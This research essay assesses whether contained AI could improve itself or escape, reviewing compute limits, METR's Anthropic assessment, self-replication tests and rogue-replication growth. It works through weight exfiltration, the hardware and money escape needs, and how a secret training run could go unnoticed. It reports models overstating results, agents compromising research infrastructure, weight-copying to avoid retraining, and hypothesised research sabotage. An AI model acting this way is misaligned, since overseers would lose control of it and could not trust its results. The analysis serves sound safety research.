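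Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute, and better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Its reply is that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, yet software progress has not slowed. That is good evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about fixed compute, because the total supply of compute grew throughout those years. Forethought's own estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year. (Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software.)

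Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They showed that if it is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still *λ* > *β*. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause one without AI, a scenario Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

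Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. But when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. The two results conflict on the most important question, whether labour can make up for a lack of compute, and Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right.

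The data cannot settle the question either. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests nine times what they assumed, although the definitions may differ. An error of a constant factor in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

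### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which gives the right answer when both are steady. Their results fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns without new hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found compounding returns quite plausible but warned that the measures of both effort and progress are poor. Tadepalli collected these figures for comparison:

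| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, on automated research | Software doubling times | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, on speed and size | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

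Tadepalli also objects to the simple model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks.

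AI capability probably meets its condition. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can manage doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Efficiency is close to the threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out limits on experiments and training compute. A contained system would face those limits, so its chances should be lower than those of a developer's own automated research programme.

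Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort improves software efficiency by about 1%, and estimate that this improvement adds about 0.065 points to the index. For AI improvements to keep driving further improvements at this rate, that gain must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

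Actual gains seem to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that range, as they reported in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be increasing. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

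That conclusion depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. Using ten in the same calculation raises the returns from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% from the survey. The two ends of the interval give returns of 0.6 and 3.6.

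### Why the estimates disagree

The speed of software progress is hard to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long trend. Epoch AI found estimates for the first stage of training with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. None of these estimates fully captures the later stages, which now contribute a great deal.

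It is also unclear what the estimates measure. If much of the progress came from better data, it may not continue in a system cut off from new data. Part of the progress came from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. A contained system could use distillation to make smaller versions of itself that need less compute, but copying its own abilities does not by itself produce a better model.

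Some methods also help much more at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If progress mostly works like this, past gains came partly from scaling up, and a system without much hardware could not repeat them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once algorithmic progress gets ahead of the available compute.

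They also give the best reply, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. An AI restricted to a small amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that work well there, and nobody knows how many exist. The evidence for dependence on scale is also limited, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a billion times less than the largest current runs.

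### Benthall's limits on self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the theory of prediction to argue that self-improvement has limits. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a roughly constant rate and there is no explosion.

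To find out which is likelier, Benthall considered prediction, which he took to be part of intelligence in any field. An ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without data.
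- It can get better data, which requires contact with whatever it is trying to predict.

An AI that only rewrites its own code eventually runs out of improvements. It then needs more hardware or data, and containment can restrict both.

The argument shows that a limit exists, but not that it is near. If Epoch AI's guess is right, the compute needed for a given ability has been falling tenfold a year, so recent systems were far from making the best use of their hardware. Researchers have also improved AI systems' equivalent of prior beliefs by testing new designs, such as the transformer, and keeping those that learned better. Benthall could reply that the test results are data, but an AI with chips to experiment on can generate such data inside a data centre. The limits he and Reed describe apply best to knowledge of people, markets and the physical world.

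### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper kind of AI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects the scaling assumption. He believes large language models will never reach superintelligence, but a different, more brain-like AI will. Once that kind of AI is clearly doing something impressive, he guesses it will take only 0–30 person-years of research to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* forecast, in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. He also expects one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, and legal limits on large training runs would not apply to a project of that size.

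His main evidence is the human brain. A single design, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, let humans invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign for each task. Comparing compute offers some support. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second, Karnofsky's figure for a human-level AI, then twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10²² operations. That is one twenty-thousandth of Nesov's estimate for the largest training run of 2026. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, Bostrom's upper estimate, the total would still be only a twentieth of that run.

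Byrnes separately argues that the final stretch, from human-level to superhuman AI, would be short. In his view, language models rise quickly by imitating human text and then have trouble going beyond it, whereas a brain-like system has to work everything out for itself. Most of the work would be getting such a system to do anything useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed little extra to go from the level of a skilled Go player to far above it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a system can play millions of games against itself. Research and business lack these advantages, and he does not show that a human-level system would improve as easily there.

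Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though no one has found it, because important ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time even when the rewards are large. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not resolved despite a $1 million prize. He expects language models to serve only as ordinary research tools in the search for the method, like search engines, rather than find it themselves. But his concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

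If language models cannot meet premise 1, the first AI that does will be of the new kind, which Byrnes expects to go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence in two years at most. Developers would have very little time to use it at human level. If he is wrong about language models but right that a method needing little hardware exists, a contained system might find it. The 0–30 person-years do not include that discovery, which researchers have failed to make for decades. But after the discovery, the system would need so little hardware that its developer might not notice the extra use.

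### Improvement without a new large training run

A system can also become more capable without anyone training a new model from scratch. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Forethought points out that a compute bottleneck stops progress only if it blocks every route to better AI, and that several routes need few large experiments.

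The simplest option is to let the system think for longer about each problem. Cunningham and colleagues combine two older studies into a rough estimate that training a model with ten times the compute helps about as much as running the old one with 9 to 90 times the compute. They warn that the estimate is out of date. If it is roughly right, a contained system could match its successor on a few selected problems, but it would have to run far fewer copies. Better code for running the model would recover some of those copies on the same chips.

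The benefit of longer thinking normally ends with the task, but memory can preserve it. A system that keeps notes on what worked does not have to rediscover it, and all its copies can read the notes. Tools that search the system's past work or check its proofs can also improve later attempts. Engineers call the software around a model its scaffolding, and a system that writes good software can improve its own scaffolding.

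Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights. A developer trains a finished model a little more on selected examples, which could include the model's own best work. This takes very little compute compared with the original training. Training Nesov's 2026 model on another billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original run. The hard part is getting examples good enough to teach the model something, and the system can produce those most easily in programming and mathematics.

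Nobody has shown that these methods could take a system from human level to far beyond it, but they weaken the scaling assumption because none of them needs five weeks of a company's entire hardware. Because of these methods, a developer trying to establish premise 1 has to test the system with as much time, memory and software as it will have in use, and test it again when any of those change. The developer can keep the weights read-only, erase notes and limit thinking time, although each restriction makes the system less useful for long projects.

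### Whether the AI would want a successor

Salib argues that AIs would fear more capable AIs, and that fear could deter an AI from building a successor even if it had enough compute. Salib says an AI may not know how to give its successor the same goals. Developers can write down what they reward in training, but the system may learn different goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in a game where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a game with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI that retrained itself, even with exactly the same rewards, might end up with goals its earlier version would oppose. It could not copy its goals directly to prevent this, because nobody can yet locate them in the weights.

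Salib expected AIs to recognise this danger before they could improve themselves, since most people can follow the argument but very few can advance AI research. The timing has fitted this prediction well, as GPT-4 could explain the risk in 2024, when it was still poor at machine learning research. But recognising the danger has not stopped AIs from helping to build their successors when people ask them to. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Current systems may lack the lasting goals that would make them care about being replaced. Whatever the reason, their willingness to help leaves a developer little basis for expecting later systems to refuse.

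The argument is also weakest for the improvements that need the least compute. Longer thinking, notes and better tools don't change the weights, so the AI has little reason to fear that they will change its goals. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". He is reassured that an AI building a chip factory would be conspicuous, but an AI could make its own code run faster without a factory. Fine-tuning is riskier because it changes the weights, though an AI could make a small change, examine the result and restore the old version. Fear of a successor would therefore most discourage large training runs, which a shortage of compute already prevents.

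An AI might also expect its developer to replace it anyway. It would then be choosing between its own successor, which might share some of its goals, and one that people had designed to have different goals. It could prefer its own even if that successor were dangerous. Salib suggests that AIs would respond by preventing people from building more capable systems, for example by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code and producing false results that lead to dead ends. This sabotage might delay superhuman AI, but a developer using the contained system for research could no longer trust any of its results.

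## How much AI research current systems can do

To build a successor, a contained system would need skill as well as compute. In 2026, several groups measured how well current systems do AI research, but "AI doing AI research" can mean three things. An AI can help human researchers get more done. It can replace them, carrying out whole projects with its developer's permission and on its developer's chips. Or it can build a successor on its own, without its developer's knowledge.

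The containment claim requires only that acting alone be impossible, because a developer can rule out assistance and replacement by not giving the system any AI research to do. If the developer assigns it such research, even assistance breaks premise 2, because that premise also rules out substantial help to people who build a successor. Those people would at least know what they were building.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

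The most detailed evidence on how much AI assists AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

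*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main public measure. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
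| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as they had before, gaining about as much in one year as they previously had in two. The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with no lasting change in speed, which is how it could look from the public models alone.

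METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, and without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

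Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's published figures cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

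### Other explanations for the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI, rather than because AI was assisting its research. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents were not good enough. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a separate acceleration, one might expect some company to have sped up twice, but each sped up only once.

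This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, whose best models had already begun improving faster in 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. But its estimate of AI's share is for the present pace and draws on the redacted evidence, so the public data are not enough to tell which account is right.

Another possible cause is more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to buy them more chips for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

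software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase (in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The formula is moderately good news for containment. It implies that ten times the labour would make progress ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if compute stayed the same. A system working in secret with ten times the labour and 1% of the compute would progress at about 45% of the original pace.

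In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labour Anthropic's researchers effectively have. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If both had contributed equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, Cotra estimates that this speedup in methods is two to three times.

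Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and AI adds only labour, a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the gain. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report twelve. If Tadepalli is right about the extra research compute, the true figure could be much lower.

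In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that if more labour alone roughly doubled the pace of progress, compute cannot be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe, although it might become one later. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

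### What the companies say about their own research

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic's published figures had been more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in an August document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

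The difference matters because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

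Staff estimates such as the twelvefold figure deserve less weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

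By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so it does not show that the agents did three times as much work as the researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot in that time.

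OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks to sort the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents rose in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

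More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's code output described testing product ideas faster than before but finding good ones about as often. Still, an AI that only writes and tests code does much of the work of AI research. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 455* that most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems, and that this speeds up everyone who works on AI.

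### How long a task AI can finish

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do a task, and *h* is the AI's time horizon. The AI has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. The constant *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself takes.

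*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

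METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and a good choice of research direction is hard to reward when nobody will know for months whether it was good.

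Results from ordinary work are also less impressive. In its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI looked again at the tasks its researchers delegate to agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's data with projections from METR's tasks. For the best models as of September 1, the projected horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. This implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Google's was about 9 minutes.

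A single curve of the kind METR uses can fit both OpenAI figures. With *β* at about 0.57, it gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover different models and months.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. METR's tasks have a clear goal and a known way to check success, while a researcher may delegate something vague or even impossible. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data. Scoring also matters. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

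Neither kind of horizon translates directly into faster research. METR (2026) explains in a January note that estimating the speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. An agent that succeeds at half of the day-long tasks it is given is very useful to a researcher who can quickly spot the failures, but much less useful when checking takes as long as doing the work.

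### Whole research projects

To replace researchers, an AI would have to find ideas worth testing and recognise which ones work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that tests this. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the human-written paper on that method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

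A score of 100% meant matching the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

The experiment used only one method as its standard, and researchers usually publish a method because it worked, after many other ideas, including other people's, failed. A competent researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of 100%. The agents' budget was also small by industry standards. The low scores are good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a strong new method on demand, but weaker evidence about what thousands of copies would find with a company's resources.

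In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research, so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers read the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. But the failures came at the same stage as in METR's and Epoch's tests, after the code was running. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that tests with easily verified answers have encouraged people to think full automation is closer than it is.

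These results are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. Agents that cannot finish a project alone can still speed up research a great deal, because a person can supply the judgement in a few minutes and leave hours of engineering to them. METR made a similar point in its May review, which criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

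The gap in judgement may close soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that judgement will improve as fast as skills that are easier to measure.

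### Building a successor in secret

None of these studies tested whether an AI could build a successor without its developer's knowledge. In all of them, people assigned the work and provided the hardware. An AI acting alone would also need to obtain the chips and hide the project. Current systems' failure to complete research projects done openly therefore suggests that they would also fail at a secret one that depended on a new idea.

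But a successor may not require a new idea. Epoch asked its agents to invent a method, whereas an AI inside a company could apply the company's existing methods and code on a larger scale, or use them to continue training an existing model. That is mostly engineering, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do without help. Poor research judgement is therefore less of a barrier for an AI that uses known methods. Its main obstacles are getting access to chips and avoiding detection.

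OpenAI reported in September that after it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the allocation of chips to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. A company that tracks its hardware this closely should notice a secret training run that occupies a large share of it for weeks. Continued training on a few chips would be much easier to miss. Usage records also help only if the agents cannot alter them, and OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

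## What escape requires and what an escaped system could do

Premise 3 is that the system cannot end up running on computers outside its developer's control. To run there for long, an AI would need a copy of its weights, hardware that can run them, money (unless it steals the hardware) and time before someone shuts it down. None of these requires the ability to build a better AI, so a system that satisfies premise 2 may still violate premise 3.

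### Weights, hardware, money and time

Customers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI send requests to its servers and get text back, but the model's weights stay on those servers. An AI that wants to run elsewhere has to copy its weights out, and the file is large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Nesov's estimated model of 2026 has 1.3 trillion active weights, which alone would fill 1.3 terabytes at one byte each.

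A developer can slow the escape of a model this large by capping how much data leaves its network. At one megabyte a second, 1.3 terabytes would take 15 days to get out. But a company with many customers cannot set the cap that low. Twelve million copies writing at human pace produce roughly 600 megabytes of text a second, or 1.3 terabytes every 35 minutes. The cap therefore suits a closed research system much better than a commercial product.

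An AI could also escape without taking its own weights. Air and colleagues suggest that it might distil itself into a smaller model or use one that is already public. Either way, the escaped model would probably be weaker than the original and might have different goals. Salib thinks this risk of different goals would make AIs wary of building successors.

The weights then need chips with enough memory to hold them. The Qwen model runs on two Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, while the active weights of Nesov's model would need at least 17 H100s. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips. Smaller models need less memory. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older chip, and is within the size range that Epoch AI considers practical for a top gaming card.

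Renting two H100s costs $5–8 an hour, or about $44,000–70,000 a year. A human-level AI could probably earn that much by doing ordinary work online, if it could open accounts and pass identity checks. But it would be competing with its own developer, which may sell the same model's work at close to the cost of running it. Fraud might pay better, but victims can report it to the police.

How long the system can keep running depends on who is looking for it. A cloud company can cut off a customer as soon as it knows what the customer is running, and the owner of a hijacked server can disconnect it.

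### Copying takes far less compute than training

The ratio of training compute to running compute, which lets a developer run millions of copies of a new model, works the same way for a system on stolen chips. Suppose that Nesov's 2026 model escaped and took over 1,000 H100s. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for ordinary service, each chip performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One copy at human pace needs 3.4 × 10¹³, so each chip could support about seven copies. Repeating the model's training run on the same 1,000 chips would take

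1.3 × 10²⁷ ÷ (1,000 × 2.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 170 years.

| H100 chips | Copies at human pace | Time to repeat the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 1,700 years |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 170 years |
| 10,000 | 71,000 | 17 years |
| 100,000 | 710,000 | 1.7 years |

An escaped population could grow a hundredfold, from 700 copies to 71,000, and still be more than a decade away from training a system as capable as itself. A successor trained by the same methods would normally take even longer. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* bases its case on this asymmetry between copying and training.

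The numbers of copies in the table are a best case for the AI. The memory needed for long projects can cut them by a factor of forty. Based on the token counts that Epoch AI measured, 7,000 copies would do the work of 240 to 2,400 people, which is still a sizeable organisation, and they would need no salaries.

The asymmetry also does not protect against kinds of improvement that need less compute. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about nine hours on 1,000 chips, and an escaped system would be free of any limits its developer had placed on its weights and notes. Premise 1 is therefore less secure after an escape.

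### Tests of whether AI can copy itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first broad measurement of these abilities, RepliBench, in 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. Air and colleagues report that in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups.

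AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, followed 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time.

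Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested a whole sequence by telling an AI agent to break into a server, install a working copy of a model there and start it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
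| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models copied the Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. The Qwen models copied themselves, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeding in 19% of runs and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%.

In another test, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. But when Air and colleagues measured the three steps separately with the larger Qwen model, the success rates were only 19%, 9% and 6%. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would be completed if each step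 got a single attempt.

The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the agents were given its address. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find suitable servers on the real internet, which they think is probably the main obstacle. Their results show that installing a working copy is no longer difficult for leading models, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a copy could survive outside. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released far stronger models. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI models might soon be able to replicate and sustain themselves on other machines without human help, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*.

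Escape depends on whether a system would try as well as whether it could. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself, but researchers have produced attempts in staged situations. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%.

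While the measured ability of AI systems to replicate autonomously rose, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay releases.

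### What would limit a rogue population

According to Air and colleagues, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. Unlike a single escaped system, a population of such agents cannot be stopped by one shutdown. Defenders have to find every copy, because any they miss can start replicating again.

Whether the population grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before someone disables it:

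*R* = *a* × *p* × *L*

Here *a* is the number of suitable servers that a copy finds and attacks each day, *p* is the chance that an attack produces a working copy, and *L* is the number of days a copy survives. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* stays below 1.

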